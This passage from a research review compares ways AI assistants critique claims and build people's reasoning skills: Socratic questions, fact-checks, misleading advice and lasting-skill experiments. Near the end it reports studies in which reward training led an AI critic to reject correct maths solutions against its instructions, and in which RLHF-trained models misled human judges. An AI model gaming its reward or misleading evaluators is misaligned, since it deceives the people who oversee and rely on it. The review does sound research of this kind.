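| With wrong AI overview and copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview clearly did harm. People with the copilot were 14 points less accurate than those who had only search results, and the difference fell short of significance only because Bink and colleagues had set a strict threshold to allow for testing four hypotheses (p = 0.043, against 0.0125). Their claim that the two groups matched is therefore generous.

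The last two groups saw the same kind of overview, so the difference in their accuracy measures the effect of the questions themselves. The copilot group was 9 points more accurate, but the groups were so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 24. The experiment therefore found no reliable benefit, but it can't rule out a useful one.

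The copilot also failed to get people to search more, which was one of its purposes. Nearly everyone who had it used it, and 92% turned to it before searching. They spent about three minutes on the conversation, and more than half then opened no search results. Across all groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for people who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, but the conversation probably used up time and patience that participants could have spent reading. They were earning £1 for a study meant to take seven minutes, and someone worried about their own back might have persisted for longer.

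Participants in every group also strongly preferred good news. When the first result they clicked had a preview that gave a clear yes or no, the answer was "yes" 97% of the time. This would help explain why 89% of people were right about melatonin, where the answer is yes, but only 42% about antioxidants and 33% about traction.

Many users wanted an answer and resented the questions. One pointed out to the copilot the problem with asking people for facts they don't have: "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another found the questioning "tedious and time consuming". Others liked it, including one who said, "It made me question myself, which was good."

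The copilot had no access to participants' searches or results, so it mostly asked about their general approach to searching. It could not point out that the overview contradicted the Cochrane review three lines below it. A better design could give it that access, and its questions could then show participants who lacked a relevant fact that their sources conflicted.

### Teaching fallacies and improving essays

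*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a Socratic tutor for the kind of flaw that Danry and colleagues studied. LFTutor splits a person's argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects them. It asks for evidence if that is missing, and challenges the assumption if it is doubtful. If the argument is complete but still flawed, LFTutor refutes it, so the tutor isn't purely Socratic.

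One of their illustrations is an argument that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for examples of the friend's behaviour harming the candidate's performance. The imagined student replies that the candidate also had problems once the friend's scandals came out, which answers the question but brings the student no closer to seeing the flaw. A request for evidence can lead someone to look for more support for a bad argument, whereas asking whether people are generally responsible for what their friends do would test the assumption directly.

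Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and a plain chatbot about passages from American presidential debates that they had considered logical. They rated LFTutor as more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35. The researchers did not measure whether participants became better at spotting fallacies, so the study does not yet show that LFTutor is effective.

The study does show how hard it is to keep a language model in a Socratic role. In simulated conversations with students who defended a fallacy, GPT-4o with simple instructions to act as an educator held its position only 9% of the time. LFTutor, which has a second model check each reply, did so 88% of the time. Without that check, LFTutor asked properly for evidence in 55% of conversations, down from 96%.

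Favero and colleagues had teachers assess students' writing. At four Swiss schools, 65 students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with help from either MAIKE or a simpler chatbot. Both chatbots used the same language model, and neither would supply answers or write any of the essay. The analysis left out three students who had barely engaged with the task.

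Essays improved for 40% of the students with MAIKE and 41% of those with the simpler chatbot. On logical cogency, the score closest to reasoning, 17% improved with MAIKE and 34% with the simpler chatbot. The study is too small for that gap to show that MAIKE did worse, but the gap doesn't suggest that MAIKE did better. Overall scores fell for three students with the simpler chatbot and for none with MAIKE.

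Students who used MAIKE spent more of their messages on ideas and fewer on matters such as wording. Excluding confused and off-topic messages, ideas made up 62% of the average student's messages with MAIKE and 48% with the simpler chatbot, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.087). Among MAIKE's users, those who more often discussed an idea and then made a substantial edit tended to improve more. The researchers examined thirteen such measures, so this finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it would suggest that answering a question helps only when people use their answer.

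Because the simpler chatbot also withheld answers, the study compares elaborate questioning with more ordinary tutoring and can't show how either compares with telling students what is wrong. Favero and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more positive results. Wang found that second-language writers with a question-only assistant improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more than writers with ordinary feedback from peers and teachers. Namaziandost and Teng found larger gains in critical thinking with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI.

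*Critical Inker* makes the comparison that the Swiss study lacks, but only in a pilot with seven people. Three saw the logical flaws in their essays marked in red with explanations, and four used a chatbot that asked about the same kinds of flaw. People liked the clarity of the markings, although one found the display complex. One of the chatbot's users said that it "let me think for myself". Another complained that it had asked a question that the next sentence of the essay already answered. Comments from seven people can help a designer, but they can't show which version improves reasoning, let alone whether people reason better once the questions stop.

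### Committing to an answer first

Designers can also prompt people to think without Socratic questions, through "cognitive forcing". This interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it can reduce overreliance on AI. Hugenroth and colleagues count it among the designs that help people evaluate information critically, but note that users often find such designs harder and like them less. Users of the search copilot had similar complaints.

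The main difference is that cognitive forcing delays the answer, while Socratic questioning withholds it. Cognitive forcing can therefore help even people who lack the facts. Someone who doesn't know whether traction helps back pain can guess, then learn by reading the evidence. Cognitive forcing also doesn't require an AI system that can find the weak point in an argument. But it doesn't help people find the weak point themselves, and the advice they eventually see may still be wrong.

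Committing to an answer first does not give much protection against a persuasive adviser. All the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment committed first, but consultants still talked many of them out of right answers. They might have done worse without committing first, but the experiment had no group that didn't. Commitment can also make people too stubborn. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, many people stuck with a wrong first answer when the AI was right.

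### Visible flaws and missing facts

The contrast between the studies by Danry and Bink suggests that questions work when the flaw is visible in the text but fail when the person lacks a relevant fact. People can complete a piece of reasoning when they have all its parts, but they can't learn the result of a clinical trial by reflecting on it.

The evidence for it is thin, because the two experiments differed in much more than the kind of gap. Danry and colleagues used specific questions from a system that was always right, and people could answer them in seconds. Bink and colleagues used general questions in a long conversation, next to an overview that was deliberately wrong. The copilot's users could also have looked up the missing fact in the search results on the same screen. They struggled partly because the questions took up time they needed for reading.

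A visible flaw may be necessary for questioning to work, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. With the Swiss essays, MAIKE asked students about flaws in their own arguments and avoided questions that required research, yet the essays improved no more often than with the simpler chatbot. Perhaps improving an essay takes more than spotting a flaw, or perhaps the simpler chatbot also got students to think.

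A flaw that one reader can see may also be invisible to another who lacks a necessary fact. Sabouri and colleagues' hint about Nike and ASICS reveals a flaw only to readers who know who founded Nike.

A proper test would vary what participants lack separately from the form of the critique. Some participants would judge a bad argument that contains everything needed to see through it, and others would judge a bare claim that only outside evidence could settle. Half of each group would get a question and half a direct explanation. The test would also need sound arguments and true claims, to show whether questions merely make people suspicious. If this account is right, questions should work better than direct explanations for the bad arguments and worse for the bare claims.

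Questions could work better in disputes about values than in disputes about facts, because the person already has much of what they need. For example, someone who judges climate protesters and farmers differently for blocking roads can look for a relevant difference without doing any research. But if the assistant always picks examples that embarrass one side, its questions will be as biased as openly arguing for the other.

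### When a question hides a verdict

Most readers can tell that the expected answer to "Does it follow that other government actions would fail too?" is no. A leading question like this is an indirect verdict, because people can work out what the assistant thinks from the question without examining the argument.

The way an assistant uses questions can reveal its verdict even if the wording is neutral. If it asks "How does that follow?" only when it has found a mistake, users will learn that the question means "you are wrong". The chatbot in *Critical Inker* has a progress bar for the flaws it has identified, and it adds a revision note only after the user has described the problem. A user who sees no flaw might invent one to move on.

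Khemlani and Moore found in *Evaluative feedback can improve deductive reasoning* that people solved more logic problems correctly when they learned whether their answers were right or wrong. AI questions could help partly by hinting at the same information. This is unlikely to explain the whole result in Danry and colleagues' experiment, because the AI explanations also came from a system that was always right, and they helped less than the questions.

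The danger is greater when the assistant is mistaken. In a test on 100 pairs of statements, the model behind *Critical Inker* judged 87% correctly, so a user with a sound argument will sometimes face questions about a flaw that isn't there. Users can check the reasons given for an explicit verdict, but when asked a question they have to supply the reasons themselves, and may then mistake the assistant's error for their own discovery. Questions can also contain false assumptions. For example, "Why did the researchers hide the vitamin C results?" assumes that they hid them.

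Developers could test for hidden verdicts by showing people the questions without the arguments and asking them to guess what the assistant thinks. If most people guess correctly, the questions reveal its view. Developers could also have the assistant question sound arguments as often as flawed ones, but users who already find the questions tedious would have to answer more of them. More easily, the assistant could state its view openly: "I think there is a gap between your evidence and your conclusion, but I may be wrong. Can you see one?" The user still has to look for the gap, but knows that there may not be one.

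## Experiments that compare several styles at once

Results from separate experiments aren't enough to rank the styles, because differences between them could come from the claims, the participants or the AI model. For example, the GPT-5.1 fact-checker checked news headlines, the debates were about COVID-19, and the Socratic copilot addressed medical questions. A ranking requires an experiment that tests several styles on similar people under the same conditions, and few researchers have run one.

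### Eight forms of advice

Sabouri and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with human participants. Each of the 98 participants judged 40 claims, with optional advice, and learned immediately after each final answer whether it was right. The advice came from eight advisers, each with its own animal picture. Each adviser used one form of advice for five claims.

| Form of advice | What it did | Did accuracy rise? |
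|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Stated the key fact from Wikipedia | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Step-by-step explanation | Reasoned that the Great Wall only had to withstand weapons like swords and spears, so it didn't need reinforced concrete | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Absurd advice | Described the noble gases as "generous gases maintaining high-class stature" | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Distorted evidence | Left out or altered the key fact | Yes (p < 0.01) |
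| Misleading advice | Hinted that a series about New Yorkers takes place in Los Angeles, where its production company works | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Competing interpretations | Asked whether the baseball player Ty Cobb's birthplace was part of Atlanta, or even in the country of Georgia | Unclear (p = 0.064) |
| Reframing | Surrounded the date of nitrogen's discovery with details about "noxious air" | Unclear (p = 0.088) |
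| Socratic questions | Asked how Nike and ASICS are connected | No (p = 0.57) |

Average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.3%. Direct evidence and step-by-step explanation did best, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. In one passage, step-by-step explanation ranks first with a gain of 21.6 percentage points and absurd advice ranks second with 17.7, but direct evidence is missing from the ranking. In another passage, direct evidence has the largest gain.

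Socratic questions did not improve accuracy, and participants took 18 seconds longer per claim with them than with direct evidence. Participants moved towards the right answer barely more often than away from it. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people kept their original opinion when they couldn't answer the question, which fits the idea that questions don't help people who lack a relevant fact.

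Confidence rose after every form of advice, including Socratic questions, so some people became surer without becoming more accurate. Preferences were also a poor guide to which advice improved accuracy. Participants liked reframing best, although its effect on accuracy was uncertain, and ranked direct evidence in the middle. They praised advice that was "short and sweet" and disliked being asked questions.

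### Why absurd and misleading advice seemed to help

Surprisingly, absurd advice worked about as well as direct evidence. Sabouri and colleagues tentatively suggest that when people notice an adviser is talking nonsense, they also examine the claim more carefully. But they did not check whether participants noticed the manipulation, and there are more ordinary explanations.

One is general scepticism, which raises accuracy when most claims are false, as 26 of these 40 were. If a form of advice made people 20 percentage points less likely to believe any claim, their accuracy would rise by six points even though they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. The eight forms can't all have had the same number of false claims, since 26 isn't divisible by eight. If four of a form's five claims were false, the same scepticism would raise accuracy by 12 points, almost as much as the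 13-point gain from distorted evidence.

Absurd advice could also contain the answer. One claim was that noble gases are odourless and hardly react with anything. The absurd advice contained a joke about their good manners, but it also described them as odourless and "good at showing less reaction", so a reader could ignore the joke and use the facts.

The immediate feedback may also have helped. Participants could recognise an adviser by its picture, learn that it was unreliable and stop trusting it. In an experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters. In one part, an AI adviser argued across four conversations either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In a fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of.

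| Adviser's record | Students persuaded, with feedback | Students persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation became much more wary of the unreliable adviser. Students who got no feedback showed no significant difference in trust between the unreliable and reliable advisers (38% and 48%). People who ask an assistant about a contested claim rarely find out right away whether it was correct, so they would have little chance to learn that it was misleading them.

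These results don't justify deceiving users. Direct evidence and step-by-step explanation raised accuracy without deception, so misleading advice would be unnecessary even if it helped. It would also help only people who saw through it, and others could end up believing something false. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, most models that argued for a theory made people believe it more. Sabouri and colleagues warn that people who discover the manipulation may lose trust in AI tools generally, and they recommend against giving misleading advice without users' knowledge and consent.

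### Separating form from information

The forms also differed in how much decisive evidence they gave, so direct evidence may have done well because it contained the answer rather than because of its style.

Other features of the design make the ranking uncertain:

- Each form always came with the same five claims, so an easy set could make a weak form look good. Recruiting more participants would not fix this.
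- Two of the researchers wrote the advice by hand. A poor result for Socratic questioning could reflect five poor questions.
- Advice was optional, so participants may have stopped asking advisers they found annoying.

The debunking experiments in *Just the facts* came closer to isolating the effect of form, because most versions of the dialogue kept the evidence and changed something else. Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the dialogue's effect. In the first experiment, the ordinary dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, but only 3.8 when the model had to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument.

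The version without evidence built as much rapport as the ordinary one but averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect.

However, the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the ordinary dialogue's effect. Form could therefore still make a difference that the experiment missed but that is large enough to interest a developer. None of the versions relied on Socratic questions. All of them argued against the participant's belief, so the results can't show which style best protects people who are already right.

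### Counterarguments for students

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) studied learning rather than contested claims. It randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots, which they used to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One was an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. Another asked students to explain the answer back, a third challenged them with counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives, and the fourth gave hints.

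The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group scored than the ordinary chatbot's users. The p-values are adjusted for the three comparisons on each task.

| Chatbot | Academic concept | Coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining back | 0.74 (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Counterarguments | 0.32 (p = 0.97) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Hints | 0.56 (p = 0.25) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

Only hints clearly helped, and only on the puzzle. The paper reports the counterargument group's improvement as significant, but neither of that group's corrected p-values is below 0.05. With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. It also compared each new chatbot only with the ordinary one, so it doesn't establish that hints work better than counterarguments.

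Students could skip the counterargument chatbot's quizzes, and on average they answered only 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 they saw per task. The experiment therefore tested the effect of offering quizzes more than the effect of answering them. Compulsory quizzes might have taught students more, or only annoyed them. With optional quizzes, this group reported the most mental effort but the least frustration.

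The effects of form and information are again hard to separate, because the three new chatbots gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and offered summaries and quizzes that it lacked. Students also had no prior opinion about the coins to defend, and the researchers did not test them again later.

### A pilot with simulated people

*Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compares steelmanning and Socratic questioning using simulated participants. A small language model, Llama 3.1, played 159 young adults, who each discussed with an AI partner whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of tackling climate change. The partner gave the strongest case against the participant's view, asked Socratic questions or provided balanced information.

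On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the statement rose by 1.37 after balanced information and 1.06 after Socratic questions, and fell by 0.42 after steelmanning. The explanation suggested in the thesis is that the steelman may have provoked resistance. But the steelman argued against each persona's own view, so if most personas initially agreed with the statement, the fall would mean that the steelman had persuaded some of them.

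Either way, the result describes how one language model responds to another instance of itself. The personas gave unusually uniform answers, and Ekşi warns against generalising from them to people. The thesis is useful as a trial run because it exposed practical problems, such as 121 missing answers out of an expected 477, that researchers could fix before recruiting real young adults.

### What a fair trial would look like

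Two experiments on checking AI answers are useful models for a better trial. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check AI-generated answers about science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants had the full article, some three relevant passages and some an AI explanation. Passages saved time, and people judged the answers about as well as with the full article. Explanations also saved time but made people less likely to notice wrong answers. If every answer had been right, the explanations might have seemed to save time without doing any harm.

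A fair trial should also give everyone the same evidence, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues did in *Show me the evidence* (2026). All 208 participants could open the same two documents for each claim, whichever kind of AI explanation they saw. Sharing evidence this way can make the AI's contribution hard to measure. In early sessions, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking participants whether the claim was true and asked whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research. A trial that still asks people to judge the claim needs evidence that takes some interpretation.

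For the vitamin C claim, every participant could receive a sheet that summarises the ski-school trial and the large trials in the general population. A fact-checking assistant would say that the claim is false for most people and point to the large trials. A Socratic assistant could ask which trial included people most like the participant. It would not give the answer, but the participant could work it out from the sheet.

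The full trial could have six groups, one for each style and one without AI:

1. Researchers recruit people from both sides of each dispute, as Rahman and colleagues did for COVID-19, and randomly assign them to the groups.
2. Each person reads ten claims with their evidence sheets, judges them and states a probability that each is true. Half the claims are true. They come from a large pool, and the researchers rotate them so that every claim appears equally often with every style.
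3. The assistant criticises the person's judgment using only the evidence on the sheet. The group without AI rereads the sheet for about as long.
4. Everyone judges the claims again, without learning the right answers.
5. Two weeks later, everyone takes an unassisted test on new claims.

Some of the critiques, perhaps three in ten, should be wrong. A wrong fact-check would misread the evidence, and a wrong Socratic question would point to a flaw that isn't there. A devil's advocate doesn't need planted errors, because it will argue against some people who are right. Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong critiques, so that a developer can estimate the overall effect for an assistant with a different error rate.

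This trial would isolate the effect of a critique's form, but real assistants also have to find the evidence. A developer choosing between two products would need another trial in which each assistant supplies the information it normally would.

### How many people it would take

Suppose one style leaves people 60% accurate and another leaves them 65% accurate. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is roughly:

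> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 judgments per group.

Ten judgments from one person give less information than ten from different people, because someone who is good at judging one claim tends to be good at judging others. If the correlation between a person's judgments is 0.05, the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, which is 1.45. They then need about 2,130 judgments per group, which requires 213 people per group, or 1,278 people for six groups.

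A group size of 213 is enough for one planned comparison. Comparing each of the five styles with no AI takes five tests, which raises the risk that at least one will show a difference by chance. Researchers can limit that risk by lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 1%, but they would then need about 317 people per group, or about 1,900 across the six groups. They should also recruit extra people, because some will skip the delayed test. In Zhu and colleagues' study of political dialogues, about a third of participants did not return after two weeks. At that rate, even a study with one planned comparison would have to start with about 320 people per group for 213 to finish.

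Harm from wrong critiques is harder to measure, since each person would see a wrong critique before only three of their ten judgments. With 213 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about eight points in accuracy after wrong critiques, but not a difference of five points.

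## What people can do after the assistant is removed

After reading a fact-check about vitamin C, someone may remember ten days later that the tablets don't prevent colds. They may also have learned how to check such a claim, and look for large trials when a friend recommends zinc. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) calls remembering the correction "object-level learning" and learning the method "metalearning".

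Testing whether people learned the method requires claims they haven't seen before. If a test repeats the vitamin C claim, people may answer correctly from memory alone. Repetition also makes a claim more believable, whether or not it is true. This "illusory truth effect" can hide learning when the claim is false and be mistaken for learning when it is true.

### A month of conversations about fake news

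Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants first judged four news items on their own. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two were real and two were AI-generated fakes. Participants then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot, judged them again, and finally judged four new items without help.

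Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

The study can't establish that the chatbot caused the decline, because every participant used it. People who didn't use it might have declined just as much over the month, perhaps because they got bored or because the later fakes were harder to spot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group.

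Participants judged the new items straight after their conversations, when they may have been tired or used to having the chatbot decide, so their accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. That accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but the margin of error includes no change, so the experiment doesn't show that people lost any lasting skill. It also gives no sign that they gained any, even though the researchers had removed the six items (out of 55) that the chatbot got wrong.

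However, 18 of the 67 participants came to trust the chatbot after starting out sceptical, and one of them wrote that it "taught me how to identify true information".

The researchers also examined which conversational styles were associated with better judgment. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047). Socratic questions may build skill, but the researchers tested many correlations, so this one could be due to chance. Guiding questions were also more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversations (0.46), so the chatbot may have asked more of them when people were already doing well. Devil's advocacy was associated with worse judgment during the conversation, but it was too rare to support a conclusion.

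### The Althea experiment

Churina and colleagues did include people who had no AI help. Their chatbot, Althea, retrieves evidence about a claim, including ratings from professional fact-checkers. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups:

- The summary group saw Althea's verdict straight away, with the evidence and sources behind it.
- The guided group chose which checks to run, such as looking into the source or finding opposing arguments. They gave their own view after each check and made the final judgment themselves.
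- The news group read unrelated news.

The researchers later recruited another 321 people for a self-search group and told them to spend a few minutes checking each claim with any websites, tools or strategies they would normally use.

Participants judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. About ten days later, they took another test without Althea. The table shows the share of correct answers.

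| Group | Straight after the task | Repeated claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both forms of AI help immediately put people about one standard deviation ahead of the news group (d = 1.04 for the summary and 1.00 for guided exploration). Ten days later, about a third of that advantage remained on repeated claims. By contrast, the effect of the conspiracy dialogues described earlier showed no sign of fading after two months.

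The advantage had disappeared on new claims, where the two AI groups did about as well as people who had only read the news. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so a small lasting benefit or harm is still possible.

The news group's results also show why repeated claims are a poor test. Among members who came back, accuracy on repeated claims fell from 58% to 49%, even though they had never seen any corrections to forget. The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem more true, could explain the drop, since most of the claims were false.

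Leaving the final judgment to the user was not enough to build lasting skill. The guided group tried more kinds of check than the summary group (an average of 4.0 out of five, compared with 3.1), but people who tried more kinds were no more accurate ten days later. However, Althea showed the guided group its interim decision after each check, and one of the checks could return a rating such as "True" from the fact-checking site Snopes. The experiment therefore didn't test an assistant that withholds its verdict throughout.

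### Whether searching alone builds skill

The self-search group beat every other group on new claims by at least 15 points. Churina and colleagues explain this with research on "desirable difficulties", forms of practice that lower performance at the time but improve memory later. People also tend to remember an answer better if they worked it out themselves. If this explanation is right, developers face a trade-off, because the help that most improves people's immediate answers would teach them the least.

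But the researchers recruited the self-search group later instead of randomly assigning people to it. Its members were similar to the others in age, gender, education and politics, but they may have been better at judging claims from the start. Only the earlier groups took a test of reflective thinking, so the researchers couldn't compare the self-search group with them on that.

Dropout weakens the comparison further. Only 46% of the self-search group took the second test, compared with 67–75% of the other groups. Those who returned had scored somewhat higher in the first session than those who didn't (75.8% compared with 71.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. As a pessimistic check, Churina and colleagues removed enough of the self-search group's top scorers to offset its higher dropout. The group's accuracy on new claims fell to 63–67%, still above the other groups but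 no longer significantly so.

The people who returned were 75.8% accurate when they could search the web and 77.1% accurate on the later test, which they were supposed to take without tools. It is odd that their accuracy didn't fall when they were no longer supposed to search. They may have learned a lot, or they may have been good judges all along. Some may also have opened another tab during the online test, as they had done in the first session. Checking claims without being told to would be a valuable habit, but it wouldn't show that they had become better at judging claims unaided.

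The randomised part of the experiment shows a large immediate gain but no lasting skill. It doesn't show that AI help reduced people's later skill, because the AI groups ended up no worse than the news group. To find out whether AI help prevents people from developing skill, researchers would need to randomly assign people to Althea or self-search and give both groups the same test. They would also have to keep the self-search group from dropping out. Its members rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, while the other sessions got at least 4.7.

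### Interventions built to teach

Althea and the GPT-4o chatbot dealt mostly with the specific claim being evaluated, while other interventions teach a general method that people then apply themselves.

Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a misinformation playbook that teaches people how false claims persuade. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as borrowed authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. Participants read how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together, then practised spotting them in three claims. The full briefing also included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

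Everyone then rated 20 claims. The full briefing did not significantly improve discernment on average, but its effect depended on how familiar people were with a claim's topic. On unfamiliar topics, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.80. On familiar topics, it grew by only 0.04. People may rely on signs of persuasion when they don't know the facts, which would explain the difference. The result suggests the playbook could help with claims too new for anyone to have checked.

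The evidence is limited. AI wrote all the false claims, so the finding may not apply to false claims written by people. Participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers. They also judged the claims in the same session, so it is unknown how long the gain lasts.

Debiasing training has better evidence on that point. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested computer games and videos that teach people to avoid common biases, such as confirmation bias. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out these biases. After each level, the player learns how biased their decisions were, then practises on new problems with immediate feedback. The videos explain the biases and how to avoid them, but include no practice.

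The researchers ran two experiments, each on three biases, and retested people 8 or 12 weeks later with different questions. The table shows how far bias scores fell from their level before training.

| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
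| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

In the first experiment, the game also reduced confirmation bias on types of problem it hadn't taught. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests three times, but that wouldn't explain why the games generally worked better than the videos. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that practice and personal feedback made the difference. Knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the videos were better at teaching people to recognise the biases but worse at helping people avoid them.

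Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training works when nobody mentions bias. They offered the first experiment's game to business students in Paris, who later had to solve a case in an ordinary class. Nothing connected the case to the game, and different staff ran the two. In the case, which was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The story made racing look like the better choice, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

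Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. This is a relative reduction of 19%, which matches the journal's online abstract, but the paper itself gives 29%. Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained within the previous 11 days, but only 57 students had trained that long before.

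Students chose their own training dates, so keener students may have signed up earlier. Those who trained before the case did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference in decisions was at least as large when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had trained within three days before or after the case.

Greater caution could also explain the result, since withdrawing from the race was the right decision. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this did not statistically explain their choices. A better test would include a second case where racing was the right decision.

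The game and the lateral-reading courses described earlier gave people repeated practice. An AI assistant could do the same by having someone judge a claim, explaining what they missed, and then giving them a new claim. Churina and colleagues suggest adding quizzes to Althea and having users work out the verdict again for themselves, but they haven't tested either idea.

### If an accurate assistant is always at hand

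One could reply that lasting skill hardly matters because people can keep using the assistant. Half of American adults already use a chatbot, according to a Pew survey that Churina and colleagues cite. People with Althea were 84% accurate, while even the self-search group reached only 77%. When a good assistant can check a claim, using it is better than relying on one's own skill.

An assistant helps only if people consult it. Someone scrolling through dozens of posts has to notice that a claim is doubtful before they can check it. Suppose people are 84% accurate with an assistant and 60% without, and that a course would raise their unaided accuracy to 65%. The course would add half a percentage point to their overall accuracy if they consult the assistant about nine claims in ten, and 4.5 points if they consult it about one in ten. Some people also have to judge without help, such as jurors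 who aren't allowed to look anything up.

The assistant must also be accurate on the claims people bring to it. Almost all the claims in the Althea experiment already had a professional fact-check that the system could find, which is rarely true of breaking news. Even on ten of those claims, general-purpose tools from around September 2025 differed in accuracy. ChatGPT got all ten right, but Perplexity treated a hoax about a humanoid pregnancy robot as true and began its answer on a false claim about the Obamas' house by calling it "mostly true", before concluding that it was false.

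People still need to be able to judge the assistant itself. As one of Althea's users said, "I would have to fact check the AI." A second assistant can help, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and if the two disagree, the person still has to choose between them. Being able to judge an assistant matters most for the people who rate AI answers during training, since their mistakes can affect every user.

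Judging an assistant is a narrower skill than checking every claim from scratch. It includes reading past the first line, opening the cited source and noticing when a story is too recent for the assistant to have information about it. An unassisted test doesn't measure this skill, because there is no assistant to judge. Measuring it requires a trial with planted errors, like the one outlined earlier.

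## Training assistants to give critiques that help

A developer can train an assistant in four steps to steelman opposing views or to check a claim before agreeing with it.

1. The developer writes down principles, such as "state the opposing view in terms its holders would accept".
2. People or AI models write example dialogues that follow the principles, and the assistant learns to imitate them.
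3. Raters compare the assistant's critiques. Ratings are expensive, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them.
4. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many critiques, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant towards whatever scored well.

In a cheaper variant, an AI judge supplies the scores instead of a model of human ratings.

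Training with rewards can override a critic's instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told an AI critic that its primary duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions to maths problems. But they rewarded the critic when a judge rejected the solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A second critic, told only to make the strongest case against the solution, ended up behaving the same way.

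### Why approval can select the wrong style

Raters can only approve of what looks right to them. In a comparison by Sabouri and colleagues, the form of advice people liked best was not the one that most improved their accuracy.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected people's ability to judge a model's work. They used small models, now several generations old, that answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the training, the models were barely more correct, but people approved of their work more often and made more mistakes in judging it.

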